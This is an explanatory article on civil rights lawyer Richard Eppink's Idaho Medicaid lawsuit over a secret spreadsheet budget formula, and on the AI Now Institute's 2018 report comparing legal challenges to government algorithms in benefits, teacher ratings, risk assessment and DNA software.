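# Richard Eppink and the AI Now Institute's "Litigating Algorithms" report

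## Eppink, the 2018 workshop and the law behind it

Richard Alan Eppink, who goes by Ritchie, is a civil rights lawyer in Boise, Idaho. In 2012 he helped a group of adults with developmental disabilities sue the state over how it set their yearly limits for care. The state turned out to be using formulas in an Excel spreadsheet. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, is named for the first plaintiff's initials and for Richard Armstrong, then director of the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, which runs the care program. In June 2018 Eppink presented the case at a workshop in New York for people who had challenged government algorithms in court. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), published that September, describes the lessons of the workshop.

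The report is about the "algorithmic decision system," meaning software or a formula that makes, or heavily shapes, a government decision about a person. The term is deliberately broad, covering both DNA-matching programs too complex for a laboratory technician to check by hand and Idaho's spreadsheet, which Eppink has called rudimentary.

### Eppink's career

Eppink studied at the University of Idaho and the University of Virginia, and looked at ways of teaching communities about their legal rights during a Fulbright Fellowship. He then joined Idaho Legal Aid Services with the title Justice Architect. According to its *About Us* page, the organization is the state's largest nonprofit law firm and handles civil cases for people with low incomes.

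Accounts differ slightly on where the lawsuit began. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) wrote in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, AI Now's follow-up to the 2018 report, that people whose budgets had dropped contacted the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Eppink (2023) wrote in *AI in Government*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, that the lawsuit began at Idaho Legal Aid. The dates favor his account, because the plaintiffs filed on January 18, 2012, and he started working at the ACLU of Idaho that May, according to its staff profile, *Richard Alan Eppink*.

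He stayed with the case after the move. He ran the ACLU of Idaho's litigation program for nine years as its Legal Director, and in November 2014 he argued the plaintiffs' side before the federal appeals court. By 2023 he was Of Counsel to the ACLU of Idaho, meaning he kept a formal tie to the office without being on its regular staff, and practiced mainly at Wrest Collective, a nonprofit law firm in Boise that he co-founded. The firm relies on community funding and charges clients on a sliding scale.

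### The workshop of June 22, 2018

AI Now was then a research institute at New York University. Its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) lists its research areas as bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labor and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure. AI Now held the workshop at NYU Law with the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. The MacArthur Foundation supported the workshop. The workshop's date comes from the AI Now Institute's blog post about the day, *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

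Many papers and conferences had already dealt with algorithms in policing, schools or health care, but mostly one field at a time. The organizers wanted to compare fields and discuss the practical work of suing, such as finding evidence that someone's rights had been violated, framing a complaint and deciding what remedy to ask a judge for. The AI Now Institute describes the event as the first in the United States to do this across different areas of law.

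The first of the workshop's five sessions covered Medicaid and other government benefits. In the second, Martha Owen, lead counsel for the Houston teachers' union, presented a suit over software that rated teachers by their students' test scores. A panel of social scientists and technologists then discussed how experts help lawyers, judges and jurors follow the technical evidence. In the fourth session, Blase Kearney of the Public Defender Service in Washington, D.C., presented a juvenile case in which the judge had refused to admit a violence-risk assessment. The judge applied the Daubert standard, the test US courts use to decide whether expert or scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit. The day ended with a session on software that prosecutors use to link suspects to DNA from crime scenes.

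The organizers asked the presenters the same nine questions. Several were about how a case starts: who brought the problem to the lawyer, why sue rather than organize, lobby or go to the press, whom to sue and where, and on what legal theory. Others were about the investigation, such as whether the lawyers hired experts before or after filing, and whether they learned about the algorithm through public records requests, interviews or discovery. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The rest were about what remedies were open to the client and what the lawyer would do differently. Presenters also brought complaints, expert reports and court orders for the others to read.

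The published attendee list has eighteen organizations, including the national ACLU, the Innocence Project, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Center for Constitutional Rights, Microsoft Research, Upturn, and Yale and Columbia universities. Most are legal advocacy groups or public defenders. No agency that ran one of the disputed systems is on the list, nor is any company that had sold one. That makes sense for a strategy meeting, but it means nobody was there to give the other side of each case.

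Eppink was one of three primary presenters in the Medicaid session. The others were Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who had challenged a similar algorithm that allotted hours of home care, and Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program. Jennifer Lynch, a senior staff attorney at EFF, moderated.

There is no further record of his part. The session summary is about two pages long and uses phrases like "we heard" and "we learned" without attributing points to individual speakers. A remark about agencies copying another state's assessment tool might have come from Eppink, De Liban, Edwards or someone in the audience, so it would be a mistake to quote the summary as his opinion. The main sources for his own views are a 2017 interview and the 2023 testimony, where he speaks under his name. In the 2019 report, Richardson and colleagues also attribute second thoughts about the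 lawsuit's strategy to him by name.

### The care at stake

Medicaid, the joint federal and state program that pays for health care for people with low incomes, has long covered institutional care for people with serious disabilities. Federal law also lets states offer an alternative, in which a person who qualifies for institutional care waives that entitlement and gets support at home or in the community, often at lower cost. Idaho's version for adults with developmental disabilities, the DD Waiver, covers services such as skilled nursing, help with chores, supported employment, transportation and home-delivered meals.

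The program had 3,288 participants in July 2013, according to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the federal appeals ruling in the case. Each participant had an assessment every year. The state's budget tool, the spreadsheet at the center of the lawsuit, turned the results into a dollar figure, and the participant had to plan a year of services that cost no more than that.

### Why a benefit counts as property

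The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process, one part of that guarantee, requires the government to give fair notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away a protected interest. It doesn't set the size of anyone's benefit, so a state meets the requirement if it explains a cut properly and hears objections fairly, even if the cut stands.

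Someone who wants this protection for a welfare payment or a care budget first has to show that it is property. New York argued in the 1960s that welfare was a privilege, so ending it took nothing from anyone. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1970 because people who meet the legal conditions for welfare are entitled to it by statute, as the encyclopedia entry *Goldberg v. Kelly 397 U.S. 254 (1970)* recounts. Under the Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the state must give a welfare recipient timely notice with reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence in person, before it stops payments. The state must let the recipient bring a lawyer but need not supply one.

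Two years later the Court set out the general test, that a person must have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to the benefit, not just a need or desire for it. Judges look for the entitlement in statutes and regulations. The Ninth Circuit found that Idaho's rules listed covered services, required the state to set each budget by individually measuring need, and required the service plan to follow from the budget. Together, these rules entitled each participant to covered services up to the budgeted amount.

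The state argued that because it reassessed everyone annually, nobody could expect a budget to last beyond the year. The judges answered that the annual review was a procedure for changing the benefit, and that a state cannot shrink a property right by pointing to its own procedures for taking it away. A legislature can decline to create a benefit, but once the benefit exists, the state has to follow due process when taking it away. The state also argued that a lower budget deprived nobody of anything, since a participant could win the money back on appeal. But people need notice to prepare for that appeal, and the court thought it illogical to deny them notice because they had a right to a hearing.

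A notice must give the agency's reason in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. A recipient who gets only a new dollar figure has no explanation to dispute. Federal Medicaid regulations separately require an agency to state its reasons when it reduces covered services.

Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, courts have weighed three factors to decide how much process is due. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho set them out in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the trial judge's main ruling. The first is the private interest that the government's action affects. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, together with the probable value of extra safeguards. The judge weighs these against the third, the government's interest, which includes the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require.

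If an agency leaves the reasons out of its letters, the *Mathews* test would favor requiring an explanation, because someone who depends on daily help has a great deal to lose, an outsider can't spot a wrongly entered score without an explanation, and adding one costs the agency fairly little. A full hearing before every cut is harder to justify because it costs so much more, and in *Mathews* itself the Court held that the government could stop Social Security disability payments without one. The factors have no units or fixed weights, so two careful judges could reach different conclusions on the same facts. The middle factor is the risk of mistaken deprivation. Evidence that a formula often gets budgets wrong bears directly on that risk, so lawyers in these cases look for statisticians.

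### When the reason is a secret

A trade secret is business information that has value because competitors don't know it. The law ordinarily protects it from those competitors. In a benefits case, the person asking to see it isn't a competitor, and the secret may be the reason for the decision. If an agency used a confidential formula to cut someone's budget, it can't both keep the formula secret and give the explanation that due process requires.

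Eppink told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that at the start he had expected to simply ask the state why people's figures had dropped by 20 or 30 percent. The state's lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret, even though the department had written the formulas itself and had no vendor's product to protect.

Private companies can make a more serious argument for secrecy. Idaho's budget tool used scores from the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), a copyrighted assessment. Its publisher told the court that copying would reduce its sales and that people who had seen the questions could tailor their answers. Both concerns have some merit, but participants need to be able to show someone a page they think the assessor scored wrongly.

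Courts can soften the conflict by releasing only the relevant pages, under a protective order that limits what people may do with them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho suggested this for the SIB-R. In the Houston teachers' case in 2017, a federal court described a blunter remedy, in a passage that Eppink later quoted to the Senate. If a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the court said, the remedy is to strike down the agency's policy and leave the secret alone. The agency would then have to find another way to make those decisions.

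### One case for thousands of people

A successful challenge to one person's budget fixes only that budget. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and once a judge certifies the class, the court can order relief for all of them. Class actions suit challenges to budget formulas because the state applies the same formula to everyone. In Idaho, 16 plaintiffs represented about 3,600 people. The class included everyone in the program, or applying to it, who went through the annual evaluation.

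The Ninth Circuit wrote that twelve plaintiffs filed the suit, while Eppink remembers thirteen. The caption of the court's opinion lists thirteen people by their initials and three more by their full names. The total is 16 because the trial judge merged a second, nearly identical suit with the first in 2013, so Eppink's figure looks right, unless one of the thirteen joined after the filing.

De Liban's Arkansas suit was not a class action, so it could not bring relief to every person whose hours the state had cut. Richardson and colleagues report that his side therefore put much of its effort into the press and public education, hoping that political pressure would help the people the court order could not.

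### What the evidence can establish

The court record is by far the best source for the facts of the Idaho case. State employees had to answer questions under oath, and the state's lawyers had good reason to challenge any errors by the plaintiffs' experts. How much a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the case. In 2015 the appeals judges considered only whether the trial court had acted within its discretion in finding the plaintiffs likely to win, and did not decide that they had won. The record also covers only one state, so it can't show whether Idaho's problems were typical.

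The workshop is more useful on that point because lawyers from several states and fields could compare their findings and discuss tactics, money and regrets, which rarely appear in a judgment. Their account is good evidence of how these systems fail, but it doesn't reliably show how often, because they were talking among allies, mostly about cases they had won, and people seldom sue over a system that works.

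Only later events, above all what Idaho built to replace its spreadsheet, can show whether the victories lasted. Influence is harder to determine. A law review article or government document may cite *K.W. v. Armstrong* because of the ruling itself, the workshop or press coverage, and a footnote seldom gives enough information to tell which.

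## What the Idaho court record shows

### Cuts without reasons

In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare revised the budget tool and repealed a rule that had let participants ask an interdisciplinary team to reconsider their budgets. Many budgets fell that autumn, and the letters announcing the new amounts gave no reasons. The Ninth Circuit later noted that the department told each participant only that it had used the assessment and the case file to calculate a dollar figure.

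The *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (Eppink, Piotrowski and Durand, 2014) lists each plaintiff's cuts. A complaint is one side's allegations, but these are mostly dollar amounts that the department itself had assigned and could easily have corrected.

Christie Mathwig, who appears in the court record as C.M., had muscular dystrophy, lived in rural Idaho and needed someone with her 24 hours a day. The department first gave her a budget of $53,119.69 for 2010. She asked for reconsideration and got $105,500. Her next budget was $82,576.32, and by then the department had stopped reconsidering budgets. Another plaintiff, N.R., lost almost a quarter of her budget even though the assessor had recorded no change in her needs.

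The lawyers' headline figure, cuts of "as much as 42%," seems to come from T.M., a 23-year-old man with autism, but the formula alone didn't cut his budget that much. His assigned budget fell by about 24%, and the department then refused part of the service plan he submitted, which brought his total loss to 42%. Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?*, a news story about the original complaint, repeated the 42% figure.

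### From the letter to the spreadsheet

Eppink wrote to ask how the state had turned assessments into budgets, and was told that this was a "trade secret". Participants could already appeal, but they saw only the assessor's answers and the final amount. One plaintiff, Breanna Mullic, had a telephone hearing. The hearing officer decided that if the department had entered the right information, the result was Mullic's budget and the officer could not change it.

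The plaintiffs sued in January 2012 and asked for an emergency order the next day. Eppink told Stanley that within a couple of weeks the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled from the bench that the state had to disclose its formula, but the written orders are a little more complicated. The *Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2012), dated February 3, restored the plaintiffs' services to their level before July 2011 and barred new cuts without proper notice and a hearing. Winmill left their other requests open and gave both sides until February 8 to agree on them.

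They agreed to a second order the day after that deadline and, on March 12, to a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case is pending. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction* required the department to give participants, on request, unredacted copies of the spreadsheets, including seven versions dated from November 2007 to May 2011. The order also covered the data behind the formulas, once staff had replaced the names. Anyone else could get the spreadsheets and supporting documents through a public records request. The state gave up the secrecy of its spreadsheets within eight weeks of the filing, at least partly by agreement, though one ruling had already gone against it.

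The formulas turned out to be in hidden cells of the same spreadsheet that assessors filled in.

### How the budget tool worked

Each year an assessor working for a state contractor visited the participant and usually also spoke to a guardian or relative. The assessor filled in the SIB-R and a form of about six pages called the Inventory of Individual Needs. The inventory covered topics such as feeding, dressing, toileting, hearing and living situation. For toileting, the assessor chose among independent, supervision, assistance and total support.

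The assessor then copied the answers into the spreadsheet, which had a dollar value for each answer that counted. It started from a fixed amount, the "constant," and added or subtracted those values. Winmill used a woman called K.C. as his example. Her constant for 2011–2012 was $24,476.75. The tool took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

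Further additions and subtractions followed before the tool reached her final budget.

The dollar values came from regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit past records. A department employee had used it to predict people's spending from their assessments and past spending. A formula built this way can be about right on average and still be badly wrong for someone with unusual needs. It also predicts spending, which may be lower than need if someone went without care in the past.

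In the July 2011 revision, the department cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. It added living situation as a factor and stopped counting whether a person needed help to move around. The tool could add money back for living situation, as it did for K.C., so the lower constant didn't cut everyone's budget by about $30,000. But the Ninth Circuit could not tell from the record exactly how the new version accounted for living situation.

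Eppink and his colleagues took sworn testimony from the department employee who devised the formulas, the head of the developmental disabilities bureau and several others. The employee could describe his method, but when the lawyers asked why the revised tool had cut some people so severely, each witness said a colleague would know, until the lawyers were referred back to someone they had already asked. They also learned that staff had brainstormed the inventory's questions and never checked whether two assessors would score the same person alike.

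Eppink, the lawyer who questioned the officials, told Stanley he didn't think they knew how bad the tool was. He thought they trusted it because it came from a statistician and a computer, and that everybody assumed somebody else understood it. Winmill quoted several of the depositions in his 2016 ruling, but he made no finding that nobody in the department could explain the tool.

### Three rejected notices and a class action

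Under the injunction, the department could resume cutting the plaintiffs' budgets once the court approved a notice explaining the cuts. The department proposed three notices over the next four years, and Winmill rejected them all.

The first notice, from March 2012, described in general terms how the department calculated budgets and attached the participant's calculation, but didn't explain why the amount had changed. The second listed four possible causes, including changes in the person's needs, in the tool and in Idaho law, without identifying which applied. Winmill rejected the second notice in a 2014 *Memorandum Decision and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho.

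The state argued that participants could work out why their budgets had been cut by comparing two years of inventory answers, which it enclosed. But the department had acknowledged that the tool ignored some of those answers, so a participant might find a changed answer that had not affected the budget. Winmill wrote that explaining the cut was the department's job. The state's stronger point was that the federal Medicaid agency had reviewed the first notice and found it consistent with Medicaid rules. Winmill replied that the court had to decide whether a notice met the Constitution's requirements.

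In the same 2014 decision, Winmill made the case a class action. The state objected that some participants had lost nothing and that others were content with their smaller budgets. Winmill answered that everyone in the program shared an interest in fair notice and a fair hearing, whatever happened to their own budget. The state also suggested that the named plaintiffs would drag out the case to keep their restored budgets, which he called baseless.

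Winmill then extended the injunction to the whole class. The state estimated that restoring everyone's budget would cost $16,357,498. The ACLU's March 2016 press release, *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, gives a much higher figure, about $30 million a year. Winmill made no finding on the amount. The state's estimate is probably the safer one for 2014, because the department had the budget records and good reason to make the cost look high.

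### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The department appealed, and in June 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld the class-wide injunction. Winmill had reasoned that participants were owed notice because a smaller budget meant fewer services. The appeals judges thought he had confused the Medicaid regulations' test, which concerns reduced services, with the due process test, which concerns property. They still thought the plaintiffs were likely to win, because Idaho's rules gave participants a property interest.

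The state made two other arguments. It said the suit came too early because nobody loses a service until the department rejects a service plan. The judges answered that a lower budget already limited what a person could put in next year's plan. The state also argued that the injunction violated the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents federal courts from making a state pay for past wrongs. The judges disagreed because the order restored budgets only from its own date onward. For the same reason, people who had gone without care before then received no money under the order.

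Judge Richard Clifton agreed with all of this but dissented in part over whether the court could also review Winmill's rejection of the second notice. Appeals courts usually wait for a final judgment, except when reviewing orders about injunctions. The majority treated the notice as a separate question, because the class would have needed protection until the department sent an adequate notice. Clifton thought the two questions were inseparable. If the notice was good enough, he argued, there was no continuing violation and no reason to extend the injunction.

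Clifton read the 2014 decision better than the majority did. In it, Winmill had written that the plaintiffs had established an ongoing violation "because the notice is not sufficient." Clifton also worried that the majority's rule would encourage agencies to send new notices without consulting the trial judge, just to get an appeal. But he did not say that the notice was adequate, so his dissent does not support the state's position on due process.

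### The data behind the tool

By 2016 the plaintiffs had the spreadsheets, the testimony, and reports from three experts. Both sides asked Winmill for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide claims without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. He ruled on March 28 in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016).

The department had built the tool from records for 2009 and 2010. Winmill traced how few of them it ended up using:

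| Stage | Records | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 3,512 | 100% |
| After discarding about 1,300 plainly erroneous records | about 2,212 | 63% |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 | 28% |
| Usable by the software | 733 | 21% |

Of the records left after the first cut, 643 had Medicaid numbers that didn't match any in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or hard to believe, including one with a yearly budget of $24 million. The software couldn't use 265 of the 998 records loaded into it, and the department didn't find out why at the time. A later analysis showed that those 265 records lacked crucial answers from the inventory.

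Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused. That percentage fits the roughly 2,212 records left after the first cut. Of the full 3,512 records, 79% went unused. The 79% and the percentages in the table's last column are calculated from Winmill's counts and don't appear in his ruling.

The state replied that the final sample was still statistically significant, so the losses didn't matter. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. A random sample of 733 people can describe a group of 3,500 quite well, but only if the missing records resemble the remaining ones, and there was evidence that they didn't. The department's research analyst, Derrick Snow, found that Region 3, around Caldwell, had substantially fewer records than its size warranted. He attributed the shortfall to a change in how the region kept its database.

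### How often the budgets fell short

The figures on how often the tool failed also came from department staff. Jean Christensen, a program manager, estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them. Snow estimated that up to 10% of budgets were inadequate. Winmill concluded that the tool would produce an inadequate budget for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people in a program of 3,600. These were estimates because the department had never checked how many budgets were too low.

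In its defense, the state said that the average participant spent less than the authorized budget. Winmill accepted that this could be true, but an average doesn't help the hundreds of people whose budgets are too small.

Before the department abolished reconsideration, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Eppink and colleagues at one point mistakenly described this as 62% of the program's participants. Staff presumably reconsidered budgets at the request of people who thought they had too little, so we can't infer from this figure how often the tool was wrong overall. It does show that staff who reviewed a disputed budget often disagreed with the tool's result, and that the department had removed a useful safeguard.

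Staff knew they needed to recalculate the tool every year but hadn't done so. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers advised it to stop all testing and improvement during the lawsuit. If so, the case may have delayed some of the repairs the plaintiffs wanted.

Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, which violated due process.

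### Appeals that few people could manage alone

The tool was bound to get some budgets wrong, so the appeals process was important. The program manager, Christensen, first reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The legislature had set that standard in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined it, so Christensen used her own judgment. If she turned someone down, the department didn't explain why. A hearing officer could send the case back but couldn't change the budget.

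Many participants had nobody to help them with this. As of March 2015, 859 of them had no legal guardian or conservator and did not live with a close relative. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, said that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and that gathering documents and witnesses for a hearing took hours. The department didn't pay anyone specifically to do that work. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked how the department made sure that a person without an advocate could appeal, Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

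Winmill applied the *Mathews* test to the missing definition of "health and safety." Participants had a great deal at stake, and unclear standards made mistakes likely. Writing standards would cost the state something but would also make hearings quicker. He also held that the department needed a commitment from a competent helper before it confirmed a cut, rather than just hoping for volunteers.

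### The SIB-R booklet

The SIB-R presented a harder conflict because its publisher held the copyright. The booklet is about 20 pages long. The assessor uses 13 of those pages to score how well a person can do everyday tasks, such as asking for food at the table. Another four deal with harmful or disruptive behavior. The assessor then copies the scores by hand onto three worksheets and adds them up. Participants could look at specific questions and answers with the department's permission, but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing.

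Winmill began with the private interest. The scores helped determine a person's budget and the services available, and a difference of a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. He also considered the risk of error substantial. An assessor could copy a number wrongly, add incorrectly or misjudge what a person could do. Without the booklet, a participant couldn't prove any of these mistakes or question the assessor about them, and the state did not dispute this.

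Winmill found that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed the concerns of the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, particularly since a protective order and limited access could prevent most or all of the harm it feared. He found a due process violation here too.

### What the plaintiffs won and did not win

Winmill ordered the department to file four plans within 90 days:

- a plan to let participants see every part of the SIB-R they need to challenge a cut, and to present it on appeal
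- a plan to get a commitment from a suitable representative for every participant before the department reviews an appeal or confirms a cut
- a plan that defines "health and safety" and describes the documents a participant needs to meet that standard
- a plan to improve the budget tool and test it regularly

Winmill also rejected the third proposed notice, though it was close to acceptable. The form had a single box for changes that the assessor "observed or verified," so an assessor who had relied on someone else's comments could tick it without explaining anything. He drafted a version with separate boxes. On the same day, he gave preliminary approval to a partial settlement that would let participants and the public inspect and copy the state's budget formulas, including future ones.

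Winmill dismissed one claim outright. The plaintiffs had argued that Idaho's rules were discriminatory on their face because the state limited their budgets but not those of people in institutions or with other kinds of disability. Winmill noted that every state benefit has a budget, and that the statute used the same words for the program serving aged and disabled people.

The judge left another set of claims undecided. The named plaintiffs said that the cuts put them at risk of having to move into an institution, which can violate federal disability law. They asked him to rule that any budget-driven cut in medically necessary services creates that risk. He refused, because such a ruling would in effect require Idaho to ignore its budget. He would have to look at the facts for each person, since the plaintiffs' disabilities ranged from muscular dystrophy to Asperger's syndrome, and some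 needed help around the clock while others seemed more independent.

The plaintiffs also didn't get a new formula. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool, so Winmill couldn't decide the question without a hearing. He told the department to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and said he would impose a remedy if they couldn't agree. He said he wasn't requiring perfection. He ruled the old tool unconstitutional but didn't set an acceptable error rate for the next one.

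### What the case cost

Winmill ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs $400,234.26 in interim attorney fees. Courts rarely award fees before a case ends, but this one had already lasted four years. The state accepted the hourly rates and total hours but wanted to postpone $173,547.50 of the award, including fees for investigating the budget tool, arguing that the plaintiffs had not yet won on those issues. Winmill refused because understanding the tool had been crucial to the arguments they had won.

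Eppink told the Senate that his side spent more than $40,000 on its experts: a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid resources and an expert on developmental disability. In 2017 he had remembered the amount as "probably $50,000." The separate award for costs was $481.46. He also counted more than 2,000 hours of work by lawyers and paralegals, although that total includes negotiating the settlement that followed the ruling.

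## What the report concluded from comparing the cases

Besides Idaho, the 2018 report covers home care in Arkansas, teacher ratings in Houston, a juvenile sentencing in Washington, D.C., and software that links suspects to DNA. In Arkansas and Houston, people sued the agencies using the algorithms. In the D.C. and DNA cases, which were criminal, defense lawyers challenged a computed result as evidence. An order against an agency can protect everyone it serves, while a ruling on evidence may help only one defendant.

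### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas recommended how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient should get, up to eight a day. The state then began setting the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. State officials said that the old system invited favoritism and that many people gained hours under the new one. Recipients answered that the state had no evidence of favoritism and no data on how many people had gained hours, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract from a 2018 news article on the website of IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute.

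The new assessment cut weekly care from 46 hours to 35 for Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, and from 56 to 32 for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that both sued in federal court in May 2016, represented by Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas. Ledgerwood soon won an administrative appeal and left the case. Jacobs's son dropped her appeal so that the lawsuit could continue.

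In July, Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas declined in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) to stop the state from using its assessment tool. After a three-day trial in October, he ruled in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) that the state had not adequately explained the cut to Jacobs. He rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough to show how the state decides. He dismissed her claims about hearings but allowed them to be brought again. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling.

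Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They argued that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the formula without properly telling the public what was changing. Judge Wendell Griffen agreed on May 14, 2018. The department says he barred it from using the formula for any recipient in the state until it adopted the rule correctly. The order applied to everyone, even though the suit wasn't a class action, because the fault lay in the rule itself.

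The victory was short-lived. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reported that the department put through an emergency rule and that Griffen held the department in contempt of court within days. The Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department then adopted a new permanent rule and Griffen lifted his ban, so the court dismissed the state's appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

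### Teacher ratings in Houston

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software owned by the private company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. A teacher's index was the difference divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and an index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and even the district couldn't see it.

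The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district asked the court to throw out all four of their claims. In U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith threw out three:

| Claim | Result | Smith's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process: teachers couldn't check their scores | Survived | Teachers had no meaningful way to find an error |
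| Substantive due process: the scores had no rational link to good teaching | Failed | Governments may use "blunt tools" |
| Vagueness: teachers didn't know how to get a better score | Failed | Teachers knew the general method and that a low score could cost them their jobs |
| Equal protection: supervisors had to match classroom ratings to the scores | Failed | Matching the ratings didn't sort teachers into classes |

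For the surviving claim, Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and had no chance to retest the samples. The teachers were in a worse position because one wrong score could alter every other score in the district, so checking a single score required everybody's data. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct individual scores promptly, since it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

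The case never went to trial. The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union, AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores for as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel of faculty and officials to advise on evaluations, and to pay $237,000 for legal fees and expenses. The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. The AI Now Institute calls the suit "ultimately successful," which is fair, but no court ruled that the ratings were unconstitutional, and the settlement lets the district use a score that teachers can check.

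### Evidence in criminal cases

Under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, a judge can ask whether anyone has tested a method, how often it goes wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether scientists generally accept it. General acceptance is one factor among several, though the AI Now Institute describes it as something prosecutors have to show.

According to the 2018 report, the D.C. judge found a violence-risk assessment too poorly validated to be admissible. In *Junk Science at Sentencing*, Sinha (2021) gives a fuller but more modest account of what appears to be the same case. T.K., who was 17, had pleaded guilty, and everyone expected him to get probation. The day before his sentencing, an evaluator using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) rated him a high risk. The prosecutor and the probation agency then asked for custody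 instead.

An evaluator using the SAVRY rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. T.K.'s evaluator had counted some behavior more than once and added up the elevated factors wrongly, and her own data supported a moderate rating at most. The evidence rule behind Daubert doesn't apply at sentencing, so the judge didn't have to consider any of this. He held a hearing anyway and decided not to rely on the assessment. Richardson and colleagues report that he limited his ruling to that case and then rotated off the juvenile court. Other judges there have since ordered the same assessment over defense lawyers' objections.

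The DNA software has a more mixed record. These programs estimate how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from several people. New York City's crime lab wrote its own, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in about 1,350 cases, according to ProPublica. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* recounts that in 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni found the program's source code relevant to a Daubert hearing. She ordered the lab to show the code to the defense, and in 2017 she made it public. One state judge excluded the program's results in four cases, but almost all the other judges admitted them.

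*The Right To Confront Your Accuser* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) found that the program discarded data in an undisclosed way in 104 of 439 samples, which skewed the results toward including people whose DNA wasn't there. Two of the researchers, Nathaniel Adams and Jessica Goldthwaite, had presented at the workshop and worked with defendants, so they weren't neutral, but anyone can check their finding against the published code. The lab had stopped using the program by then and has defended the science behind it.

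Commercial programs have done better in court. In 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that one of them, TrueAllele, is reliable under Daubert, largely agreeing with a 2021 ruling by another appeals court on a rival program. FindLaw expects defendants who ask for source code to face "stiff headwinds" as a result.

### Due process against trade secrets

The AI Now Institute concluded that procedural due process is especially effective against claims of trade secrecy in benefits cases. The Idaho and Houston cases partly support this, but neither court made a company publish its formula. Idaho had written its own formula, and in the Houston case Judge Smith let SAS keep its trade secrets.

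Winmill gave participants access to the privately owned SIB-R booklet, while Smith preferred to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets undisclosed. Access does more for someone whose budget has fallen. The booklet is short enough for a helper to read, so that person can find a wrong number and get it corrected. Access to EVAAS would have helped a teacher much less, because the teacher would have needed the source code and test data from across the state. Smith's remedy makes more sense in that case, although it means that nobody learns whether the old scores were right. It also requires the agency to have another way to decide. A school district can send someone to watch a lesson, but Arkansas had to allot care hours somehow, and federal Medicaid officials told the state that it could not go back to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

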